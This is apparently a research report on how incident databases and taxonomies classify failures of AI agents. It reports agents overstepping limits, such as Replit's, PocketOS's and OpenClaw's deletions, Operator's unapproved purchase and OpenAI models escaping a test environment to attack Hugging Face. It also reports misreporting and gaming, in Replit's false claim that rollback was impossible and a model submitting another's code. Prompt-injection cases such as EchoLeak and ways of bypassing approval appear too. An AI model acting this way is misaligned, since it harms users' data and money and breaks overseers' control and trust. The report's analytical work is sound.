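The database describes unintended tool use only in prose. The PocketOS summary mentions that the agent used a broadly scoped token to delete a Railway volume. It doesn't mention that the agent found the token by itself, a detail that distinguishes the case from Kiro's. The core fields name Railway's interface but don't record what the agent did through it or whether anyone had meant it to.

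Incident titles often show that an agent exceeded its authority. The Replit record's title refers to "unauthorized destructive commands", and the Operator record's to an unauthorised transaction. A text search for "unauthorized" would find both, but the PocketOS title and summary do not use the word. No taxonomy separates what someone told an agent to do from what its access let it do. CSET's intent field records whether people designed or deployed the system to cause harm, and MIT's records whether the outcome was expected.

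The current CSET edition has no field for reversibility. An earlier severity scale, which the AI Incident Database still describes, defined negligible harm as "minor inconvenience or expense, easily remedied". This scale combines the size of the harm with the ease of repair, so a very large deletion that a backup reverses within minutes has no obvious place on it. The incident summaries also cover recovery unevenly. The PocketOS summary mentions that Railway helped to recover data. The Replit summary mentions the agent's false claim that rollback was impossible and the resulting delay, but reports "significant data loss" without making clear that Lemkin got the data back, so a reader relying on it could easily code the loss as permanent.

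Failed stops are also recorded only in prose, and CSET's autonomy field could mislead readers about them. Summer Yue watched OpenClaw delete her emails and could not stop it from her phone. Both level 1 and level 2 would be partly false for this case. Level 1 requires that no human is overseeing the system, so it would make the agent look unattended. Level 2 requires that the human can override the system, so it would make the agent look properly supervised. Filtering by either level would not reveal that somebody gave a stop command and it failed.

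An incident in which an agent skips an approval is just as hard to code. Level 3 describes a system that leaves the decision to a human. OpenAI had said Operator would do this before a purchase, but Operator bought the eggs without asking. CSET's field takes only one level per system, so a coder can't record both the oversight the developer promised and what the user got.

### Does the database record autonomy?

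Two papers from autumn 2026 appear to contradict each other on what the AIID records about an agent. Wang and colleagues, in November, write that neither the AIID nor the AIAAIC records an agent's level of autonomy, how many steps it took after the last human input, any checkpoint, whether the result could be reversed, or which party was harmed. Kumar and colleagues, in September, write that the AIID partly covers agent mechanisms, because the optional CSET taxonomy includes a judgement of autonomy and GMF includes causes.

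Kumar and colleagues compared the databases' documented schemas, where the autonomy field does exist, though they note that the AIID's core schema does not require it. Wang and colleagues wanted to know what the records contain about agents, and for recent agents this field is empty because CSET stopped coding in June 2024. CSET's labels therefore cannot be used to filter the agent failures of 2025 and 2026 by autonomy, and for that purpose Wang and colleagues are right.

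They are less right about who bore the harm, since the AIID has a core field for harmed parties. But it does not record whether those parties had ever used the agent. Wang and colleagues have good reason to want this information, because they found that people harmed by highly autonomous agents often had no way to interact with those agents. The number of actions since the last human input is the least available item. No AIID field records anything close to it, and a summary written from news reports will rarely include a figure.

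According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *NatSec Impact Framework*, MIT's incident tracker, which is separate from the AIID, includes a national-security assessment of each AIID incident that classifies threats by novelty, imminence and autonomy. The Replit and PocketOS pages in the AIID do not display the autonomy rating.

Wang and colleagues themselves coded 695 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC as low or high autonomy. In 60 of them, a failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful opportunity to stop it before it took effect, and 54 of those 60 were at high autonomy. This is an example of a pattern that can't be seen without an autonomy field. The incidents are those that journalists and other sources reported, so the figures don't measure how often agents fail this way.

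### The agent labels of 2026

The AI Incident Database now has labels for agents, but they are names in its list of entities, not fields with values. In March 2026, its *Agentic AI system* page listed four incidents: the Replit deletion, Operator's purchase of eggs, an espionage campaign that a Chinese state-linked group allegedly automated with Claude Code, and a collection of extortion, employment fraud and ransomware cases involving Claude.

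The Replit and PocketOS records now carry a newer label, "AI agent systems", and other labels cover the developers and users of such systems. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* page also shows incidents listed under agent users. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly deleted most of the files in a start-up founder's home directory. In another, the same model reportedly deleted a software engineer's production database during local testing. In a third, Claude Code reportedly deleted about 48,000 live project files and their version history while repairing software.

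These labels make agent cases easier to collect, but they don't help to tell the cases apart. The records of the espionage campaign and the Replit incident have had the same label, although the agent did what its operators wanted in the first and what its user had forbidden in the second.

The labels may also miss many cases. Wang and colleagues searched the databases for the "agentic" tag, the names of 98 agent products, and titles containing "agent" or "bot". They then checked 280 of the 2,775 records that these searches had not picked up, and 23 met their criteria. At that rate, the searches missed about 230 incidents, compared with the 695 that the study kept. This estimate does not directly measure what the AIID's labels miss, because the study used a broader definition of an agent that takes in many chatbots, and its sample included AIAAIC records. It is still a reason to be cautious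 about treating any one tag as a complete list.

### The case for general categories

These taxonomies have a wider purpose than describing agents, so it would be unfair to judge them only on how well they do that. CSET developed its taxonomy mainly to identify tangible and intangible harm and to distinguish events from near misses and possible harm. A regulator who wants to compare agents with self-driving cars, or deepfakes with faulty benefit decisions, needs categories that apply to all of them. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* adds that many harmful incidents involve single-purpose systems, which policies based on broad model capabilities tend to overlook. A database that kept only agent incidents would also miss many of these incidents.

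General categories also stay useful longer. "Financial loss" means much the same for an incident in 2016 as for one in 2026, whereas a field for context compaction, which seems to have caused part of the OpenClaw failure, may be useless once developers build agents differently. But comparing incidents over time also depends on continued labeling. CSET's series ends in June 2024. MIT's continues because a machine assigns the labels, and their accuracy needs to be tested separately.

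The most practical argument is that public sources often lack the necessary details. Wang and colleagues wanted to code approval requirements, background execution and the scope of an agent's actions, but settled for two levels of autonomy because incident reports rarely documented these properties consistently enough. Kumar and colleagues had a field for tool privilege in their registry, but left it out of their analysis because too few records had a value for it. Mandatory reporting would not fully solve the problem because, as Paeth and colleagues point out, a system's logs may never have captured the relevant facts, or someone may have destroyed the logs.

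This is a strong reason not to require a long list of agent fields for every record, but it does little to justify leaving the fields out altogether. The public accounts of PocketOS establish what the token could reach, that nobody had asked for a deletion, and the eventual recovery. An editor could have coded all three, but at present they can only go into the summary. GMF already has a way to handle weaker evidence, which is to separate known labels from probable ones and attach the supporting passage to each.

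CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* instructs users to build a customised framework that fits their analytic interests and the limits of their data, and presents the AIID taxonomy as an example rather than a final set of categories. This approach would allow someone to build a version for agents.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a later CSET paper, gets closer to causes by sorting incidents into six mechanisms. Three are intentional (harm by design, misuse of AI and attacks on AI systems) and three are unintentional (AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harms, where a system causes harm through the way an organisation uses it). For agents, this improves on MIT's subdomain 7.3. EchoLeak would be an attack, Replit would be an AI failure, and Kiro could be a failure of human oversight because there was no second approver. However, PocketOS would probably fall under AI failures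 with Replit. Kiro could also be an AI failure, since the agent chose the deletion and a person failed to check it, and a scheme that allows only one mechanism per incident would leave out one of those two causes. The AIID does not list the six mechanisms among its applied taxonomies.

The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) provides a way to add a taxonomy made for agents. It calls for categories specific enough to apply to the database's incidents but not so fine that they become unwieldy, definitions clear enough to settle disputes, and a machine-readable format. It also gives preference to organisations that will maintain their taxonomy and keep applying it to new incidents, which is sensible because CSET's labels stopped just before most of the agent cases arrived.

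## What the OECD definitions and monitor record about an agent

The OECD published its AI incident definitions in 2024 and a list of reporting criteria in 2025, and its monitor fills in some of those criteria automatically from the news. The definitions mention agents only in passing. The criteria include an optional autonomy level, but nothing on tools, permissions or whether anyone could undo the result. The monitor often omits the autonomy level, and its software sometimes labels a security flaw as an incident when it is a hazard under the OECD's own definitions.

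### Definitions built around harm

*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) drew on more than 30 standards, laws and frameworks, many of which define incidents by actual harm, potential harm or both. The OECD uses "incident" for actual harm and "hazard" for potential harm. It counts near misses as hazards, whereas the AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts near harms as incidents. If a user stops a coding agent just before it wipes a database, the event could therefore be an incident in the AIID and a hazard in the OECD's monitor.

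A serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. Only the disruption of infrastructure has to be irreversible. A company's deleted database would normally count as property, for which the harm only has to be "serious", a term each jurisdiction may define. An authority could consider whether the data was recovered, but the definition doesn't require it to distinguish a deletion that the user rolled back from a permanent one.

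According to the notes to the definitions, incidents and hazards can both arise from interactions between two or more AI systems, "including agentic AI systems". A single agent that misuses a tool falls under the general phrase "use or malfunction". That phrase is broad enough to cover all seven test cases, except perhaps the telecom bot, which may not meet the OECD's definition of an AI system if it only followed fixed rules.

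In 2026 the OECD returned to the vocabulary with *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, which compares existing definitions of "AI agent" and "agentic AI" and maps them to the OECD's definition of an AI system. The OECD's summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach its goals. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a complex task and work on it over long periods with little supervision. As far as the public accounts show, each of the seven cases involved one agent at most, so the reference to several agents does not help with any of them. The summary suggests that future typologies could sort systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact, but does not suggest sorting them by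 the tools they can use, although tools are part of its description of an agent.

### Twenty-nine criteria, seven of them mandatory

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) draws 88 candidate criteria from four sources: an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems, the AIID, an OECD portal for product recalls, and the monitor. It keeps the ten that appear in at least three of the sources and adds 19 others to fill gaps. This method favours criteria that a recall portal and a general AI database share, so it is unlikely to produce fields for agents.

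The seven mandatory criteria are the title, a description, supporting material, information about the submitter, severity, harm type, and how the AI system relates to the incident. The criteria closest to what an investigator of an agent failure would want are these:

| Question about the agent | Closest OECD criterion | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|
| How did it contribute to the harm? | Relation of the system to the incident | Yes |
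| How freely could it act? | Maximum autonomy level | No |
| Did it interact with other AI systems? | Interaction of multiple AI systems | No |
| Did someone use it wrongly? | Unintended or wrongful use | No |
| What did people do about it? | Prevention, mitigation, ceasing or remediation | No |
| Which tools and permissions did it have? | None | – |
| Could anyone undo the result? | None | – |
| Did a checkpoint or stop command fail? | None | – |

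The mandatory criterion on the system's relation to the incident lets a submitter select several options, including direct cause, contributing factor and human error. Human error includes an operator's incorrect configuration or inadequate monitoring. In the Kiro case, a submitter could record both that the agent chose to delete the environment and that an engineer's role was too broad, whereas the MIT labels in the AIID require a choice of one main cause. However, "human error" would group an engineer who sets permissions too widely with one who fails to watch the agent, although the two errors need different fixes.

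The autonomy criterion has four levels. At the lowest, the system only supports a human. At the next two, it acts with a human "in the loop" (approving each action) or "on the loop" (able to intervene), and at the highest it acts with the human "out of the loop". A submitter may choose only one level, the maximum that applies. For OpenClaw, this would probably be the highest, since the agent deleted emails without approval. The form would then show high autonomy, but not that Summer Yue had told the agent to wait or later ordered it to stop.

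In 2024, Perset and Aranda listed reversibility among the further dimensions of harm that the coming framework would address, with two values, reversible and irreversible. The 2025 framework has no criterion for it. A submitter could describe a restored backup under "remediation", but that would record what somebody did, and a blank could mean that recovery was impossible, that nobody tried or that the submitter did not know.

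Perset and colleagues write that other reporting forms may make more of the 29 criteria mandatory, and that additional guidelines may help authorities get information on causes and mitigations from people with privileged access. A national regulator with a legal duty to collect reports could therefore require reports to state the autonomy level without departing from the framework, but it would have to add fields for tools and permissions.

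### How a news story becomes an entry

Most of the monitor's entries have no submitter. OECD staff were still developing a system for open submissions at the start of December 2026, and until it opens the monitor relies on software that turns news coverage into entries in five steps:

1. From Event Registry, its news supplier, the monitor retrieves groups of articles tagged with concepts such as machine learning, self-driving cars or facial recognition, about 1,000 groups a day.
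2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, filters out groups that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards, judging by a summary of each. A larger model, GPT-4o, classifies the remainder again.
3. The same models classify the individual articles from their text. If most of a group's articles get a different label from the group, the group takes the articles' label.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and assigns the harm type, severity, affected stakeholders, country and other labels. It uses three articles from different outlets, which the software picks by the outlets' ranking in their own countries.
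5. Software compares the new summary with those of existing entries using embeddings. The model looks at the ten closest entries and decides whether the new one belongs with any of them.

This method favours widely read accounts over well-informed ones. It gives no special weight to a long technical explanation from the hosting company, and it can include a founder's post on X only through an article about it.

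An entry can also preserve an early mistake about an agent incident, because the model writes the labels and summary when the entry first appears. The agent's user may find a backup the next day, and the vendor may publish its explanation weeks later. The monitor adds articles to an event for up to four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to become a separate event.

The OECD monitor also sometimes splits one incident into several entries or combines several incidents into one. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. That breach has at least three OECD entries: *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) and *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer*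 (2026). OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) combines deletions that several developers reported, while the AIID has separate records for at least two such deletions. Anyone comparing mechanisms would need a separate record for each developer's case, because the same model may have had different access and instructions in each.

### Operator: an incident of $31.43

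Operator's purchase of eggs for Geoffrey Fowler is an incident under the OECD's definition. Perset and Aranda include financial harm under harm to property and set no minimum, so the $31.43 he paid is enough. The payment was a harm even though Fowler received the eggs, because he had not authorised the order.

It is less clear whether the unauthorised order would count as an incident if Fowler had not been charged. The listed rights are human, fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and a consumer's freedom to decline a purchase does not clearly fall under any of them. If Fowler had cancelled the order before he was charged, the event would probably have been a near miss, and therefore a hazard, even though the agent had skipped the same confirmation.

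The details that an investigator needs are in Fowler's account, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. Fowler had given Operator his logins for grocery services without considering that they also gave it access to his saved credit cards. When it found eggs on a site with a minimum order, he told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. It switched to Instacart instead, and he had walked away from his computer by the time it placed the order. Permission to add items may have made a purchase look like part of the task, but nobody has established this. In a statement quoted by the NZ Herald, OpenAI referred to examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that Fowler's case was not the only one. An OECD report could include all of this in its free-text description, but users could not filter by it.

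### EchoLeak: a hazard that the monitor might call an incident

EchoLeak should count as a hazard, because researchers only demonstrated the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot and no victim is known. Rankiteo's *Aim Security*, a page on a security-rating site, also reports that Microsoft confirmed nobody had exploited the flaw outside the research. If that is right, the harm is plausible but has not occurred.

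The monitor treats similar flaws differently. One entry, OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), concerns hidden instructions in an email that could make OpenAI's research agent send out a user's Gmail data. The mechanism is close to EchoLeak's. The machine-written explanation states that "no exploitation was confirmed", yet it classifies the flaw as an incident because of its direct link to "possible harm", even though possible harm is what defines a hazard.

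Two entries about Copilot draw a similar unsupported inference. The explanation in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) treats a demonstration as "realized harm or at least a direct pathway to harm". The explanation in OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) refers to a flaw that Microsoft patched "after being exploited", but the entry's summary reports only that a security company discovered the flaw and mentions no attack on a real user.

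In December 2026, the OECD's monitor (AIM) classified real AI-driven attacks on two Greek ministries as a hazard because defenders had stopped them before they did harm, which is consistent with the OECD's definition. Together with the Copilot entries, this means that a user who filters for incidents to find realized harm may get laboratory demonstrations, while attempted attacks are listed as hazards.

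### PocketOS: no word on recovery

The monitor has an entry for PocketOS, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). It describes the loss of the production database and "all backups", a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. It omits the eventual recovery, so a reader would probably assume the data was gone, although the entry does not call the deletion irreversible. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports both the outage and the recovery, so an entry based on press coverage could include both.

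The entry also attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task", whereas Jer Crane described a destructive attempt to fix a credential problem. The software assigned the incident to real estate, among other industries, probably because PocketOS makes software for "rental" businesses, although its customers rent out cars.

The Replit entry has a more definite error. The explanation in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", although Jason Lemkin recovered the data. The error may have come from early coverage that repeated the agent's false claim that rollback was impossible.

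OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes a third deletion, involving Alexey Grigorev, founder of the data-science community DataTalks.Club. During a server migration, Claude Code ran destructive commands in Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure.

| Monitor label | Replit | PocketOS | DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|---|---|
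| Harm type | Economic/property; reputational | Economic/property; reputational | Economic/property; reputational |
| Affected stakeholders | Business | Business; consumers | Business |
| Industry | IT infrastructure; digital security | Real estate; IT infrastructure | IT infrastructure |
| System's task | Content generation; chatbots | Content generation; goal-driven organisation | Content generation; chatbots |
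| Autonomy level | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

Replit's labels are closer to DataTalks.Club's than to PocketOS's, but for reasons unrelated to how the agents failed. PocketOS differs in its consumers, a mistaken industry and the description of its agent's task. The description "Goal-driven organisation" fits all three agents about equally well, since each was doing a technical job for its user.

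The software sometimes assigns an autonomy level. In early October 2026, the OECD's *AIM* list gave the highest level to a case in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran another developer's program in a StarCraft tournament instead of its own code. Of two entries about the same deepfake video of an Indian actress, one had a low level and the other had none. The newest entries in early December had no autonomy levels. A missing level is therefore not evidence that a system lacked autonomy.

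### AIAAIC and the gaps between collections

AIAAIC's repository is much like the other two in this respect. Its columns include country, sector, developer, deployer, system, technology, purpose and the issues a case raises, so a reader can find, for example, controversies over facial recognition in policing. None of these columns covers an agent's autonomy, its checkpoints or whether anyone could reverse what it did.

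Its coverage is more of an advantage than its fields. Of 20 AIAAIC incidents and 16 AIID incidents with "agent" in the title, only six appeared in both. Someone who used only the AIID set would miss 14 of the 30 distinct incidents, and using only AIAAIC's would miss ten.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of how many incidents both collections missed. If they had chosen their cases independently, the AIID's share of AIAAIC's incidents (six of 20, or 30%) would also be its share of all such incidents, which would make the total about 53. That is probably too low, because both collections draw on the news and are likely to pick up the same famous cases. On the other hand, some matches could have been missed because one editor titled an event "AI agent" and the other "coding tool", which would make 53 too high. The sample is too small to establish how many incidents each collection lacks,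 but it is a good reason to search both.

### What a policy monitor is for

The monitor is meant to give policymakers evidence about where AI does harm and how that changes. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups media reports into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and synthetic media, and tracks which take up a growing or shrinking share of coverage. Broad labels suit this purpose because a government can decide whether deepfakes or privacy breaches need more attention without knowing which token an agent used. Comparing countries also requires labels that mean the same thing in each.

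Some of the monitor's faults matter even for this purpose. Two entries dated 3 October 2026 both include the leak of data about 146 housing-loan agents at Hyundai Capital in South Korea, which would inflate a count of Korean incidents. The monitor also lists general warnings as hazards, including Elon Musk's interview warning that AI could lead to human extinction. A rise in hazards may therefore reflect more warnings about AI as well as more dangerous systems.

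The monitor lacks detail on mechanisms, but it was never mainly meant to find causes. Ezell and colleagues observe that the AIID, the OECD and AIAAIC do not systematically record the information needed to identify causes. Adding more labels to news articles would not supply that information.

However, a policy monitor should also record reversibility. Whether PocketOS recovered its data affects how much harm the deletion did, and a government comparing losses across countries needs to know that as much as an engineer does. The OECD already has a two-value definition of reversibility from 2024, and whether a loss was reversed is often public within days. The monitor would need to revise an entry after its first news coverage to record this.

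## Choosing what to classify: taxonomies made for agents

The general taxonomies mostly classify harm, so agent failures that did similar damage tend to get the same labels. Taxonomies made for agents classify other things. In the PocketOS deletion, someone classifying harm would record lost data and a disrupted business. Someone classifying attack techniques would have nothing to record, because nobody attacked. A software engineer would look for a fault in the code and might not find one, because Railway's interface allowed the agent's request. A researcher studying how people work with agents would record that the deletion took nine seconds, too fast for anyone to stop it. All of these descriptions are accurate, but each would group PocketOS with different incidents.

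The choice also affects where the categories come from. Security teams draw them from attacks, software researchers from bug reports, and researchers who study users from published incidents. A kind of failure that rarely appears in those sources is unlikely to get a category.

### Attack techniques: OWASP and Microsoft

OWASP, a community that publishes guidance on software security, released a list of ten risks for AI agents in December 2025. OWASP (2025) says more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers contributed. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) presents the list as a response to incidents and gives an example for six of the risks. The table shows these examples and the evidence that Kumar and colleagues require before assigning a risk to a record in their Agent Incident Registry.

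| OWASP risk | Evidence the registry requires | OWASP's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | An attacker's text redirects the agent | EchoLeak |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely, within its permissions | Amazon Q |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Abuse of credentials, delegation or inherited permissions | – |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A hostile or altered plug-in, package, model or other component | GitHub tool server |
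| 5. Unexpected code execution | Code runs through a path that should not allow it | AutoGPT |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Corrupted stored text affects what the agent does later | Gemini's memory |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | A faked, altered or intercepted message between agents | – |
| 8. Cascading failures | A fault spreads beyond the place where it began | – |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | A person relies on wrong output and takes the harmful action | – |
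| 10. Rogue agents | The agent acts harmfully or deceptively outside its function or authority | Replit |

Goal hijack requires an attacker, but several other risks can arise by accident. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* lists ambiguous prompts as one cause of tool misuse and includes unintentional reuse of inherited access under privilege abuse.

The ten risks describe different aspects of an incident. Goal hijack is about how an attacker gained control, tool misuse about what the agent did, cascading failure about how far the damage spread, and trust exploitation about what a person did with the output. One incident can involve all four. When Kumar and colleagues applied the list to the 451 registry records within its scope, they assigned 964 codes, an average of 2.14 per record, and 350 records had more than one. Some of this overlap comes from their rules, which add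 codes to those a curator had already chosen. Overlap is fine in a checklist of things to guard against, but in retrieval it means two records with the same code may be alike in only one respect.

The Replit incident fits more than one category. Sotiropoulos and colleagues put it under rogue agents, which they associate with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. The agent exceeded its instructions, but nobody has established whether its false statement about the backups was concealment or a mistake. Tool misuse could also fit, because the agent ran a database command that its access allowed. The better code depends on whether "authorised" refers to Jason Lemkin's instructions or to the agent's access, and a single code cannot record that the two differed.

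Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues) in April 2025. The team drew on its tests of Microsoft's agents, reviews by other parts of the company and interviews with outside developers, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). The taxonomy divides 27 failure modes into security failures, which compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and safety failures, which typically harm users or society. It also separates failures unique to agents from those that other AI systems already had.

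Some of these definitions distinguish mechanisms that would share a harm label. In two of the paper's imagined scenarios, an agent deletes data from a database. In one, an agent assigned to add new entries runs short of space and deletes old entries to make room. Bryan and colleagues classify this as putting an objective ahead of safety. In the other, a user discussing a single record tells the agent to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table. They classify this as misinterpreting instructions. A developer would fix these two failures differently. But anyone classifying a real incident this way must know why the agent deleted the data, which is still unknown in the Replit case.

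The taxonomy handles accidents involving approvals and permissions less well. Its definitions of "human-in-the-loop bypass" and "incorrect permissions" both require a threat actor who exploits the weakness. That rules out Operator, which bought eggs without asking, and Kiro, although the category names seem to fit them. The closest category that doesn't require a threat actor is "excessive agency", where an agent with too little scoping and direction does more than people expected. In the paper's example, a manager asks an HR agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent dismisses the employee. PocketOS and Kiro fit this category well, but Replit fits it poorly because Lemkin gave explicit direction.

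Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven failure modes after a year of tests against deployed agents:

- compromise of the components an agent depends on
- redirection of its goal by instructions that look like part of the task
- false claims of identity or permission between agents
- attacks through what an agent sees on a screen
- misleading data planted early in a long session
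- abuse of plug-ins and of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools
- disclosure of the agent's internal design.

All seven concern attacks or information that helps an attacker. A red team's job is to attack, so its tests are good evidence of what an adversary can make an agent do, but much weaker evidence of what agents do when nobody interferes. For instance, Microsoft discusses OpenClaw because an audit soon after its launch found 512 vulnerabilities and because its marketplace contained malicious plug-ins. Neither problem had any known role in the deletion of Summer Yue's emails. The new category for planted session data also requires an adversary, although it sounds similar to her case, in which the agent apparently lost an instruction during a long session.

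According to the update, the weakness Microsoft's testers exploited most consistently was that human approval could be bypassed. A record that an agent had a human approval checkpoint is therefore little evidence that the checkpoint would have worked. Microsoft recommends stricter approval for actions that are harder to reverse, but it does not define any of its failure modes by reversibility.

### Breakdowns between agents and people

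Wang and colleagues classify what went wrong between an agent and the people who used or encountered it. They wrote a short description of the breakdown in each of 200 randomly chosen incidents, grouped similar descriptions, and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds. They classified all 695 incidents in their collection using the resulting 12 failure modes. Of these incidents, 453 were at low autonomy and 242 at high autonomy. The low-autonomy group includes many chatbot conversations because it covers systems where the user takes part in each contribution the system makes.

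| Stage and failure mode | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **During interaction** | | | |
| Unclear agent role | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| Boundary violation | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| **When wrong** | | | |
| Failure goes undetected | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | 60 | 6 | 54 |
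| Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| **Over time** | | | |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | 54 | 49 | 5 |

An incident can have several modes. The counts add up to 1,142, or about 1.6 per incident.

The scheme's main advantage over the security taxonomies is that four of its modes concern what a person could do about the agent: constrain it, stop it in time, regain control after noticing a problem, or repair the result. The team separated "no timely intervention" from "intervention or handoff failure" because users had different options in each. The PocketOS deletion happened too fast for anyone to react, whereas Yue had time to react but her commands failed.

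All 12 modes occur at both levels of autonomy, and Wang and colleagues conclude that autonomy changes the form of a failure more often than its category. For example, users of the companion chatbot Replika reported that it continued its sexual advances after they rejected them, and OpenClaw continued deleting emails after Yue told it to stop. Both are intervention failures. But the researchers acknowledge that this finding depends partly on how they built the categories. They derived them from mostly low-autonomy incidents, and modes drawn mainly from autonomous agents might have divided the cases differently. The difference in form also matters to engineers, because training a chatbot to accept a refusal would not stop a deletion already running on someone's computer.

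More usefully, they argue that the same model, given the same task, can fail differently depending on how it is deployed. If asked to find cheap eggs, an agent that could only report would have returned a list, but Operator was able to make payments and bought the eggs. This is a good reason to record an agent's configuration as well as its model. It also complicates the idea of a missing checkpoint, because an approval step can fail in several ways. The agent may skip it, the designers may have omitted it for the one operation that mattered, or the person may approve everything without looking. In the researchers' account of Kiro, the agent inherited the engineer's place in the approval process, so a rule meant to require a second person no longer worked.

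The scheme is weaker at distinguishing what the agent did and what access it had. "Boundary violation", the largest category, includes both Operator's purchase and a case in which an image tool lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. Both systems did more than the user had asked, but only Operator spent money. The two-level autonomy code also doesn't distinguish a user who approved a plan beforehand from one who saw a summary afterwards, although only the user who approved the plan could have prevented the action.

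### Software faults and execution traces

For *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), Shah, Morovati and colleagues analysed a sample of 385 closed issues and accepted code changes, drawn from 13,602 in 40 open-source agent projects. They derived 34 types of software fault in four groups: reasoning and control (86 faults), context and memory (67), tools and outside services (62), and infrastructure (155). The four counts add up to 370 rather than 385.

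The largest category, with 72 faults, covers dependencies and environments, such as an agent framework that will not install because it needs a package incompatible with the user's version of Python. A fault like this usually prevents the agent from running, so it is unlikely to appear in an incident database. Software projects and incident databases therefore give very different impressions of how agents fail.

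Shah and colleagues labelled each fault's type, symptom and root cause separately, which let them check how well a symptom predicts a cause. Of 28 installation errors, 26 came from "dependency drift", meaning that other software had changed in an incompatible way. Odd agent behaviour, such as repeating steps or ignoring an assigned role, predicted the cause much less well. Of 24 such cases, 12 came from problems in managing the agent's state between steps. The samples are small, but visible behaviour seems to be a poor guide to what went wrong inside the agent.

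The researchers also surveyed 145 developers, who rated the fault types' relevance at 3.97 out of 5 on average. About 84% said the taxonomy covered the faults they had encountered. This is good evidence that developers recognise the categories, but the survey did not test whether two developers would put the same fault in the same category. Some respondents identified missing faults that are closer to the seven test cases: correctly formatted but wrong outputs, approval steps that the software fails to enforce, and agents that keep running after they have finished the task.

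The PocketOS incident shows why a taxonomy of software faults can miss the important part of an agent incident. The taxonomy covers credential problems that prevent an agent from reaching a service, which may be what Jer Crane's agent ran into at the start. But the damage came from a valid token that let the agent do too much, and the deletion succeeded without any program crashing. The OpenClaw incident may fit the taxonomy better, because the category for an agent's lifecycle and state includes faulty stopping logic, but confirming that would require the code and logs.

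An execution trace, the step-by-step record of a run, could show such things directly. Cemri and colleagues derived the failure modes in their taxonomy, MAST, from traces of systems in which several language-model agents work together. Wang and colleagues describe MAST as examining coordination among agents rather than between agents and people, and Shah and colleagues object that it does not connect failures to the system's components. MAST would also be hard to apply to the test cases, since none of them is known to have involved several agents.

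### Separate fields in the Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues classify each disclosed event using several separate fields. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, academic demonstrations and court records, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. Each record needs a retrieved source and a verbatim quotation that supports the event.

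One field records who acted. In 380 records, an AI agent took the consequential action. In 69, the AI was the target, as when someone steals data from it, and in 36, a person acted on the AI's output. In the remaining two, someone only prompted the AI to respond. Other fields cover the trigger, the agent's autonomy and any safeguards. Autonomy is judged by what the agent did during the event, not by what its maker advertises. Replit's agent counts as semi-autonomous because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each, but was working on a task that Lemkin had delegated.

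The registry also separates the way an event became public from whether it did harm:

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attack or attempt observed in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability or threat | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

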